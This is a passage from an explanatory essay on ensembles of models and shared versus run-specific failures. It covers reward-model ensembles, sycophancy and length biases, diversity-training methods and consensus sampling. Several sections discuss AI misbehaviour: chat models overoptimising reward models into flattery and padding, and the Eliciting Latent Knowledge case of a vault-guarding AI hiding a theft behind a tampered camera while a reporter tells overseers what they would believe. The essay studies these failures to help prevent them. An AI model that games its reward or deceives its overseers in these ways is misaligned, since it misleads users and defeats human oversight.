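Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles the models had different pretraining seeds, and in others they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They used a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences to evaluate the answers the ensembles chose. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the original chat model when the ensembles used the largest reward models and averaged their scores.

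| Reward models used | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The mean usually did as well as any other rule or better, and the minimum was generally worse.

Reinforcement learning put the ensembles under more pressure. With the smallest reward models, the larger model scored the resulting Reddit summaries as follows:

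| Penalty on drifting ($\lambda$) | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

The last row shows overoptimisation. Loosening the penalty made the summaries worse in every column, though less so for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. With the largest reward models, the pretraining seed made little difference at the loosest penalty, where both kinds of ensemble scored about 2.36 and a single model scored 1.73.

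These figures may be too favourable, since the judge was trained on the same preferences as the models it evaluated. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences. Its judgements also favoured ensembles over single models, but showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

Coste and colleagues reported a better result. Each of their ensembles had five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different seeds, and they used a 7-billion-weight reward model as the true standard. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the training labels, because human raters disagree about that often. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, final scores were up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model. They found no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's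 minimum score or penalised variance, but they did find it with the mean when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small penalty on drifting, of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

This is good evidence that ensembles protect against errors that vary from run to run. But the experiment's design excluded errors that runs share because the labels are biased. The same 7-billion-weight model produced the training labels and judged the final answers, so any systematic bias in its judgments counted as correct. The label noise was random, so it did not consistently favour long or flattering answers. Human raters can favour such answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on human preferences, reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

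### Flaws that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also used ensembles with five pretraining seeds and looked by hand for ways reinforcement learning had distorted the answers. They describe five distortions that the ensembles did not prevent.

- The share of assistant replies written as lists rose to about 50%. It had been about 8% among both the replies that raters preferred and the ones they rejected.
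- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post doubled too. The raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- Summaries trained for consistency with their source became much shorter and left out numbers.

These flaws seem to have different causes. The raters' choices showed no preference for lists, so the reward models probably learned to favor them in some other way. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained against each member of the ensemble separately, three of the five led to about as many lists as the full ensemble did. The strength of the preference for lists may therefore depend on the seed, but averaging did not remove it.

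The reward models may be scoring the shorter summaries correctly. A summary with fewer claims and no numbers has less to get wrong, so it may be more consistent with its source. The developers also wanted summaries to be informative, but they didn't include that in the reward. Any accurate reward model for this task would also lead to shorter summaries.

The longer summaries look like the result of extrapolation. Suppose all five models learn the raters' slight preference for slightly longer summaries. If nothing in the data shows where this preference stops, each model may extend it to summaries twice as long. The models might differ in how much higher they score those summaries, but they would all score them higher. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: ensembles give useful warnings near their training data but too few far from it.

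### The same leanings in newer reward models

Later studies found shared biases in reward models from different developers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three came from Skywork and used the same training pipeline with different base models. The other two came from the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAssistant.

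In a test for flattery, a user message suggested a wrong answer to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The reward models then favoured that wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. All five models also tended to score a confident wrong answer above the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it.

An ensemble might still catch many of these mistakes. If the five models failed independently, they would all favor the same wrong suggestion only about 1% of the time. Fein and colleagues report how often each model failed, but not how often the models failed on the same questions. Even with little overlap, reinforcement learning could be a problem, because a chat model that agrees with users more often would still tend to get higher average scores.

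For each prompt, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then checked which group public reward models scored higher on average. The share of prompts on which the agreeing answers scored higher was similar across reward-model architectures.

Length is different because the bias has changed direction. The oldest of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers seem to have overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length. The members of an ensemble of old and new models would disagree about long answers, but those of an ensemble of only newer models might not.

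### Love or freedom

Reward models can also share an error because they started from the same pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work, members of the same group had compared two reward models from one developer that were trained on the same preferences. The top answer was "Freedom" for the model built on Llama and "Love" for the one built on Gemma.

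The difference was already present in the pretrained models. To see whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On another, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome the difference. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama one after that much data. The researchers used fixed random seeds, so their training experiments don't show how much the gap varies from run to run. But they found the same contrast in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models of different sizes.

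Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a mistake. The preference data contain little evidence about which is greater, and a reward model's answer seems to come from the pretrained model it was built on. Five reward models fine-tuned from Llama would probably all favor "freedom", and a developer could mistake this for a fact about human preferences. Adding reward models built on Gemma would show that the data did not determine the answer.

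Two other studies suggest that changing only the fine-tuning seed produces limited variety. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small scoring layers on top of one Gemma model with the same data, and their scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4. Some of this variance may come from harmless differences in the layers' zero points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared the errors, rather than the raw scores, of language models trained to judge answers. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge was worth only about a tenth as much as adding an independent one.

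### When the raters are wrong

All of these reward models learned from judgments that may themselves be wrong. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true quality of an answer, let $f(y)$ be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that raters choose as if flattery added $b$ points. With enough data, the Bradley-Terry fit approaches

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b\,f(y),$$

apart from a constant for each prompt. If $b = 0.5$, raters choose the flattering answer 62% of the time when two answers are equally good. A reward model that ignored flattery would predict 50%, so it would do worse on held-out judgments from the same raters. This is the structural conflict described in the first section, where ink marks helped a network to predict doctors' labels. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the estimate of $b$ more precise.

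A shortcut caused by inductive bias is different because the labels are correct. Suppose that raters reward thoroughness, and that thorough answers in the data are usually also long. A reward model could learn length because it is easier to detect, even though thoroughness would fit the data just as well. Having more careful raters relabel the same pairs wouldn't help, because they would give the same labels. The developer would need new pairs, such as long, incomplete answers paired with short, thorough ones.

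Training more seeds would fix neither problem. Better labels for the same answers could fix the first, if someone can tell that the raters are mistaken. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal their mistakes, because raters who work under the same conditions can develop the same bias, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. Replacing people with a language model doesn't necessarily help either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma labelled answers according to principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

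Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to distinguish between what reward models inherit and what they add. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or flattery, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers per feature.

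The models mostly agreed with people about list formatting. In the training data, raters had also favoured lists, choosing the formatted answer 65.5% of the time when only one was formatted. The models may have learned what people like, whether or not that preference is a good one. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. Raters in the training data had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, but people did not share the models' strong preference for jargon when it was the main difference between two answers.

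Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify slight patterns in their data. Some of this amplification can happen even when a reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly. If raters prefer the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, its score is only 0.18 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. But a developer who always takes the higher-scoring answer will choose the one with jargon every time the two are otherwise equal, which can produce a chat model full of jargon. The raters' preference may come from something that accompanied jargon in the original answers, such as expertise. If so, the models learned a shortcut and the raters made no mistake.

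They then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already favoured flattering answers less often than people did and the new pairs lowered that rate further.

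Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when reward models rely on several related features, a penalty on length alone may push training towards flattery or expressions of confidence. A developer who tests only for length would then see an improvement and miss the new problem.

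## Ensembles trained to disagree

If every training run learns the same shortcut, training more networks repeats the mistake. In the slab experiments, ten networks that all used the noisy linear feature were no more accurate together than one alone. To get real alternatives, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) independently propose training the members of an ensemble to give correct answers on the labelled data but different answers on unlabelled inputs from a new setting. A person can then label a few of the new inputs to find out which member to keep.

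Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write both methods in one form. For members $h_1,\dots,h_K$, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_{\text{train}}(h_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} A(h_i,h_j),$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the usual loss on the labelled data, $A$ measures how closely two members' answers match or depend on each other on the unlabelled inputs, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty. With $\alpha = 0$, this is an ordinary ensemble.

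### A bear on sand

In the earlier example of camels and polar bears, suppose that a classifier can use only the animal's shape or the background. Besides the labelled training photographs, we have some unlabelled ones of bears on sand and camels on snow.

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains the members one after another. The first gets ordinary training and learns, say, the background. The second has to fit the same labelled photographs, but also pays a penalty on each unlabelled one. If the two members give "camel" the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is

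$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the members would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For a bear on sand, the first member might give "camel" a probability of 0.9. If the second also gives it 0.9, the chance of different answers is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Training therefore pushes the second member to call this animal a bear and to call a camel on snow a camel. A model that uses shape does both and still fits the training photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case like this one with two yes/no features, the second member learns the feature that the first did not.

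The members now disagree about every bear on sand. If a person labels one of these photographs "bear", the engineer learns that the background rule is wrong, which the training set could not show, and can keep the second member.

The second member's answer for a white bear on sand doesn't prove that it uses shape, because it would give the same answer if it had learned the animals' colour. The engineer would need a photograph of a muddy bear to tell which rule it had learned. If it had learned colour, the engineer would need a third member to have any chance of getting the shape rule.

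### Disagreement or independence

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains all its members at once as separate output layers, called *heads*, on one shared network. It penalises statistical dependence between the heads instead of agreement. Let $p_{ij}(a,b)$ be the share of unlabelled inputs on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, and let $p_i(a)$ be the share on which head $i$ answers $a$. The *mutual information* between the two heads is

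$$I(h_i;h_j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\log\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)},$$

which is zero when one head's answer gives no clue to the other's. The full loss is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(h_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(h_i;h_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p).$$

The last term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix $p$. Without it, a head could make its answers independent of the others' by labeling every animal in the new photographs a camel.

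Lee and colleagues chose independence because two models can give opposite answers to every unlabelled input while relying on the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues object that two useful rules may also give opposite answers, and a penalty on mutual information would then reject the right alternative. Both points are correct, and Benoit and colleagues show that which one matters depends on the unlabelled data. For the camels and bears, with both animals equally common:

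| Unlabelled photographs | Agreement between background and shape rules | Mutual information | Method that favours shape as the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bears on sand and camels on snow | 0% | 0.69 | D-BAT |
| All four combinations equally often | 50% | 0 | DivDis |
| Only camels on sand and bears on snow | 100% | 0.69 | Neither |

In the second row, D-BAT's penalty pushes the second member to disagree with the first even on ordinary photographs, where both rules give the right answer. Benoit and colleagues proved that a similar pattern occurs in a simple two-dimensional task and also found it in collages of digits and vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix moved away from what suited the method.

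An engineer can't measure the mix without knowing what the shortcut is. Lee and colleagues knew the shortcut in their test on chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain as treatment, so a model could learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers gave DivDis unlabelled X-rays with and without drains in equal numbers. Even so, on patients without a drain, the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one rose only from 71.7% to 73.7%.

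### Choosing a member with a few labels

The results are much better on datasets filtered so that the shortcut predicted every training label. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. Lee and colleagues trained two heads and used 16 labels to choose between them.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
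| Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 71.5% |
| Whether a person wears heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Whether a person has wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |

The 16 labels don't explain the improvement on birds. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and used labels in the same way to pick one, it scored 36.0%. Labels can't help much if both networks rely on the background. DivDis with 4 labels also did better than two methods that trained on 128 labels from the new setting. The wavy-hair result shows that training networks to disagree can make performance worse when ordinary training already works fairly well.

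The number of labels needed to find the better head depends on which inputs people label. Lee and colleagues chose the inputs on which the heads differed most, and a single label was then enough in the collages of digits and vehicles. With randomly chosen inputs, they needed about 32 labels because the heads agreed on many of those inputs.

Choosing a member based on one label is generally risky, because even a member that has learned the intended rule will make some mistakes. Suppose that two members disagree on every picture a person labels, and the better member is right 80% of the time. One label identifies the better member with 80% probability. Labeling 15 pictures and keeping the member that is right on more of them raises the probability to 99.6%.

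More candidates don't require many more labels. Lee and colleagues prove that, to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen inputs, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. With a gap of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 36 labels for 2 heads and 67 for 100. The difficult part is getting a good candidate into the set at all.

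People can sometimes choose between heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of a training picture each head used. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew the purpose of the classifier could pick the right head. Heat maps would probably be less useful for telling a head that uses shape from one that uses texture, because shape and texture occupy the same part of a picture.

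How much D-BAT helps depends on the source of the unlabelled inputs. On tumour detection in tissue images from a hospital not in the training data, ordinary training reached 80.3% accuracy. The better of two D-BAT members reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital and 88.8% with images from a different one. On the digit-and-vehicle collages, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled collages contained cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% when they contained other things, such as frogs and cats. D-BAT barely helped on photographs of household objects, where accuracy went from 50.4% to 51.1%. These figures are less relevant to choosing a member with only a few labels, because Pagliardini and colleagues used a whole labelled validation set to pick the better one.

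An engineer can also keep all the members and treat their disagreement as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, then tested them on pictures from other classes. On these unfamiliar pictures, an ordinary ensemble often gave its answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7. On the familiar classes, the D-BAT ensemble's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

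### More features than members

Two members can represent at most two rules, and real data may contain many more. Researchers have tested this with collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. All four pictures predict the label in training, but only one does in each of the four test sets.

Teney and colleagues, in their work on the underspecification gap, used a different penalty for this task. A network's *input gradient* $\nabla f$ lists how much a small change to each pixel would change its output. For every pair of members and every training example, they penalise

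$$\cos^2(\nabla f_i, \nabla f_j),$$

which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. This penalty alone produced mostly useless variety, with models that each relied on one or a few pixels. Even 1,024 such models didn't contain an accurate one for every picture. Teney and colleagues therefore used unlabelled collages to learn how real pictures vary, and added a penalty on gradients that pointed in other directions. With this constraint, eight models were enough.

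| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50% | about 50% | 50% |
| DivDis, two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Teney and colleagues, eight models | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| On data like the test set | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

The DivDis results come from Lee and colleagues, who used a different network, so the comparison between methods is rough. Four heads clearly did better than two, but neither version learned much about vehicles. The figures also depend on someone picking the best member for each test set, knowing all the answers.

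That assumption is harder to satisfy with real images. Teney and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on the tissue images, using features from a pretrained network. Their method raised accuracy at the test hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%, but the best classifier for one new hospital usually wasn't the best for another. Labelling 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to rank the classifiers almost perfectly.

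Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, propose a method called OrthoP that trains each network on what earlier ones ignored. It looks for a small set of directions in the input data that determine the first network's output. Let $Px$ be the part of an input $x$ that lies along these directions, and $P_\perp x$ the rest. If the first network uses only these directions, then combining $Px$ from one picture with $P_\perp x'$ from another should leave its output almost unchanged:

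$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x).$$

OrthoP then trains a second network on $P_\perp x$ alone. If that network is accurate, the first one wasn't using some useful features. Morwani and colleagues report that the resulting ensembles are much more robust to random noise. This is only weak evidence about shortcuts, because random noise doesn't make features conflict with one another. A feature such as an animal's shape may also be hard to isolate this way, since the animal can appear anywhere in the picture.

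### Disagreements that mean nothing

A large enough network can fit the training data and label new inputs in any way at all, and nearly all of those ways are nonsense. Benoit and colleagues prove that an ensemble can be very diverse without containing a single useful member. The simplest case has two new photographs, both of bears, and three members:

| Member | First bear | Second bear |
|---|---|---|
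| A | Bear | Camel |
| B | Camel | Bear |
| C | Camel | Camel |

No two members agree on more than one photograph, but none is right on more than half the photographs. In general, for $n$ new inputs there can be $2n-1$ members such that any two agree on at most half the inputs and none does better than guessing.

Diversity is therefore useful only if an inductive bias makes training prefer sensible alternatives. This may be the same simplicity bias that caused the shared failure. Once the penalty rules out the simplest feature, training tends to find another fairly simple one, which is why two members are often enough. Pagliardini and colleagues say they are looking for a rule among the few simplest, so the method is less likely to work when the intended rule is complicated.

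The choice of network matters a great deal. Benoit and colleagues tried several architectures and kinds of pretraining, and found a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between the best choice and the next best. No choice was best on both of their datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet predicted poorly which would do best. Adding members to the ensemble did not close the gap. With the second-best network for telling waterbirds from landbirds, D-BAT scored 57.1% with either two or five members.

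They also showed that the best network can depend on the unlabelled data. They paired the same labelled photographs with two different sets of unlabelled ones. With the first unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18. With the second, the figures were 55.4% and 77.0%. An engineer who tested only one combination could easily conclude that the method doesn't work, or that it works reliably.

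The members may also learn a shortcut for disagreeing. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if labelled and unlabelled inputs are easy to tell apart, the second member can use the first member's feature on the labelled inputs and give different answers on the unlabelled ones. Larger networks do this more easily, so they need a weaker penalty. On the tissue images, the best penalty weight was one millionth. A strong penalty can also force the second member into errors when the first already handles the new inputs correctly. The engineer can still keep the first member in that case, but the disagreement wrongly suggests that it is unreliable.

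### When there is no equal-fit alternative

Training an ensemble to disagree addresses underspecification but not structural conflict. Lee and colleagues note that the heads will not differ if only one function fits the training data well. In the dermatology example, a model that ignored the ink marks would fit less well, so the method would tend to exclude it. It would also tend to exclude a reward model that ignored flattery if the training data were the choices of people who like flattery.

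Training an ensemble to disagree is more promising for reward models that reward length instead of thoroughness. A chat model could write the unlabelled answers, and raters would need to judge only a few on which the reward models disagreed. Someone would still have to make sure that length and thoroughness didn't always go together in the new answers.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept or goal from the situations in training to new ones. One application is the CoinRun agent that succeeded after further training, without reward information, on levels with a moved coin. An agent can learn from those levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate candidate goals, but it needs a person or a built-in assumption to determine which one people intended. The ambiguity matters less in CoinRun, because an agent can satisfy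 both goals by collecting the coin and then running to the end. But any label a classifier gives a bear on sand breaks either the shape rule or the background rule.

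## Which pattern is the greater threat to extrapolated human values

Suppose a model of human values fits every judgment people have made, and a developer wants it to rank options unlike any that people have judged, such as ways of life that no existing technology allows. The developer has no known answers to test the model against for these options. The developer could train it on easy judgments and test it on hard ones, but even the hard ones would be judgments people can make.

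### A stolen diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which every run might learn the same wrong rule. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then picks actions whose forecast video looks good to people. But some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predictor would have to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations to forecast that video correctly.

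The owners therefore train another part, the *reporter*, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different reporters would get all of these cases right, and so have the same training loss. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms, while the *human simulator* calculates what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a theft is too clever for people to notice.

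Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, but they give reasons to worry about the human simulator. If the people who label the cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Even with perfect labels, the human simulator may be simpler, because its complexity depends only on how people model the world, while the direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, which could take more steps as the predictor grows. If training favours the simpler reporter, runs might learn the direct translator with small predictors and the human simulator with large ones, so success on small systems could mislead a developer.

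Better labels may not be enough. In one proposal, a person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the result, so the labels include facts that an observer would miss. A reporter could still match all of these labels by simulating an extremely careful observer. That reporter would fail once the AI system tampered in ways that relied on physics no person understands. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's calculations, but they found no version that was sure to work.

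*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of these worries. It defines an honest agent as one that gives the answer it considers most probable. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, then every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will give the answers the evaluator would believe, whether or not they are honest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that does this. For example, a model trained on an engineer's correct labels of which programs work could learn to find bugs, or to find only the bugs the engineer would find.

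The theorem for a faultless evaluator assumes that the training method favors no fully capable agent over another. Real training has inductive biases that favor some agents, so the theorem leaves open whether all, some, or none of the runs would produce dishonest agents.

Training many reporters does not clearly help. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to give each reporter a random part of the predictor's activations, in the hope that some would get enough to answer honestly but too little to simulate a person. If simulating a person takes far fewer activations than answering honestly, nearly every selection that allows honest answers would also allow simulation, and the ensemble might contain no honest member. Other proposals reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator always gives the same answers for the same video. But a reporter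 could earn that reward by choosing at random among events a person would think consistent with the video. Ensembles trained to disagree have the same weakness.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes that the developer tell the model during training how good the oversight is, over a range of quality, and later ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. This at least gives the model a trend to extend. But the ideal evaluator lies outside the range used in training, so how the model extends the trend again depends on its inductive biases.

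Whether the diamond is in the room is a question of fact, so this problem is easier than value extrapolation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to such plain questions may still be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful system.

### When every run has the same flaw

If every run learned the human simulator, they would all report that the diamond was safe. A developer who compared the runs would see no sign of a problem, and averaging their answers would not change the result.

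The search for good options makes this worse. Suppose that run $i$ gives an option the score

$$v + s + e_i,$$

where $v$ is the option's true value, $s$ is an error that all runs share, and $e_i$ is an error specific to that run. Suppose also that all three vary independently from option to option, following bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a developer averages the scores of $M$ runs and picks the option with the highest average, true value will on average make up a share

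$$\frac{1}{1+1+1/M}$$

of the winning score. The table shows what the winning score consists of, on average, when there are 1,000 options.

| Runs averaged | Winning score | True value | Shared error | Run-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With 100 runs, the developer gets a better option than with one run, but half of its apparent value is still error. The shared error in the winner rises slightly, because one run's own errors no longer help decide which option wins. If the developer searches a million options instead of 1,000, the shared error grows to about 3.4. The winner's true value grows just as much, so the larger search is still worthwhile, but only because value and error are both assumed to follow bell curves. If very large errors are more common than excellent options, a large enough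 search will mostly find options that score well because of errors.

A flaw that comes from the training procedure will probably return when the developer trains a replacement. If the replacement then helps to check the old model, it will approve the same mistakes. Such flaws may also be hard to remove. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that abstract attitudes and goals could be difficult to change quickly between generations of language models. It adds that a company builds internal agreement and training pipelines around its written specification of how a model should behave, which makes a major rewrite difficult.

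### When each run has its own flaw

Comparing runs is only useful if a developer trains more than one. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer may train and deploy a single run. The top row of the table covers this case, where a run-specific error does as much damage as a shared one. Every copy of the deployed model has the same weights, so the error affects every user even if it would not have appeared in the next training run.

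An audit of one run also reveals less about the next when flaws are run-specific. A developer could retrain an audited model with a new seed and get a flaw that the auditors never saw. Rare bad runs, like the one maze agent in 512 with an unusual preference, are especially easy to miss.

Goals could vary in this way if they depend on what a model learns early. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarises Hubinger's account of training with high path dependence, in which even a model on the most likely path to the intended goal first learns a proxy for it. If the seed determines which proxy the model learns, or whether later training replaces it, a good result from one run is weak evidence about another.

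When two models of human values rank a strange option differently, the developer can ask people which ranking is right. But people may be unable to judge the option, which is why the developer wanted a model in the first place.

The answer also depends on how many bad systems it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose five developers each deploy one model, and each model has a 5% chance of having badly mistaken values.

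| | If the failure is shared | If failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model is bad | 5% | 23% |
| All five are bad | 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |

Independent failures are more dangerous if one bad system could do irreversible harm, but shared failure is far more dangerous if the other four systems could notice a bad one and help people stop it.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

One advantage of shared flaws is that researchers can study them in any run and fix them for every run. When researchers varied the coin's position in training, CoinRun agents stopped running past it, and nobody had to repair each agent separately. A fix for a run-specific flaw may be useless for the next run. A developer can discard a bad run and train another, but then has to audit the new one from scratch.

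This is a good argument about repair, but someone has to find the flaw first. The CoinRun researchers knew the coin was the goal, so they could see the agents were wrong. For options that nobody has judged, finding the flaw is probably harder than fixing it. Comparing runs from one procedure reveals only the flaws that vary between runs. Comparing models built in different ways can reveal some of the shared flaws too. For example, reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed over "freedom" and "love".

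Shared failure therefore looks like the greater threat when a developer trains several runs and compares them. With only one run, the developer gets no warning of either kind of failure, so run-specific failure is just as serious.

### Acting only when five runs agree

A cautious developer might let a system act on a yes/no question about values only if five runs all give the same answer. Suppose that on 5% of questions all the runs share the same error, and that on the rest each run is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are wrong is

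$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.052,$$

and the chance that all five are right is

$$0.95 \times 0.7^5 \approx 0.16.$$

On the other 79% of questions the runs disagree and the system does nothing.

| Runs that must agree | All wrong | All right | System does nothing | Share of actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 66.5% | 0% | 34% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 33% | 60% | 19% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 16% | 79% | 25% |
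| 10 | 5.0% | 2.7% | 92% | 65% |

The first few extra runs block many mistakes. Further runs mostly block right answers, because errors that all the runs share still pass. With ten runs, the system acts on about 8% of questions and is wrong on nearly two thirds of those, so unanimity among ten runs is not strong evidence that an answer is right.

These figures are pessimistic in that they include no easy questions that every run gets right. With five runs, reducing shared errors from 5% of questions to 1% would lower the share of wrong actions from 25% to 7%. Reducing each run's independent error rate from 30% to 10% instead would lower the share of wrong actions to 8% and let the system act on 61% of questions rather than 21%.

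Unanimity is harder to define for long answers, because two models almost never write exactly the same text. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that compares probabilities instead. The developer assumes that at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, finds the probability that each model gives to that answer, and accepts it with probability

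$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

After $R$ rejections, the method gives no answer. If three models assign an answer probabilities of 40%, 1% and 1%, and the developer assumes that two are safe, the method accepts the answer about 7% of the time. If all three assign it 40%, the method always accepts it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. With $R = 4$ and an average of 0.1%, that is at most 0.4%. They say that if every model is likely to give an unsafe answer, the method's output will be unsafe too. They therefore expect the method to work better against a fault that someone has planted in one model than against prompts that fool many models at once. They also note that even safe language models may overlap very little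 in the answers they give, in which case the method would often give no answer.

### Asking a person when plausible models disagree

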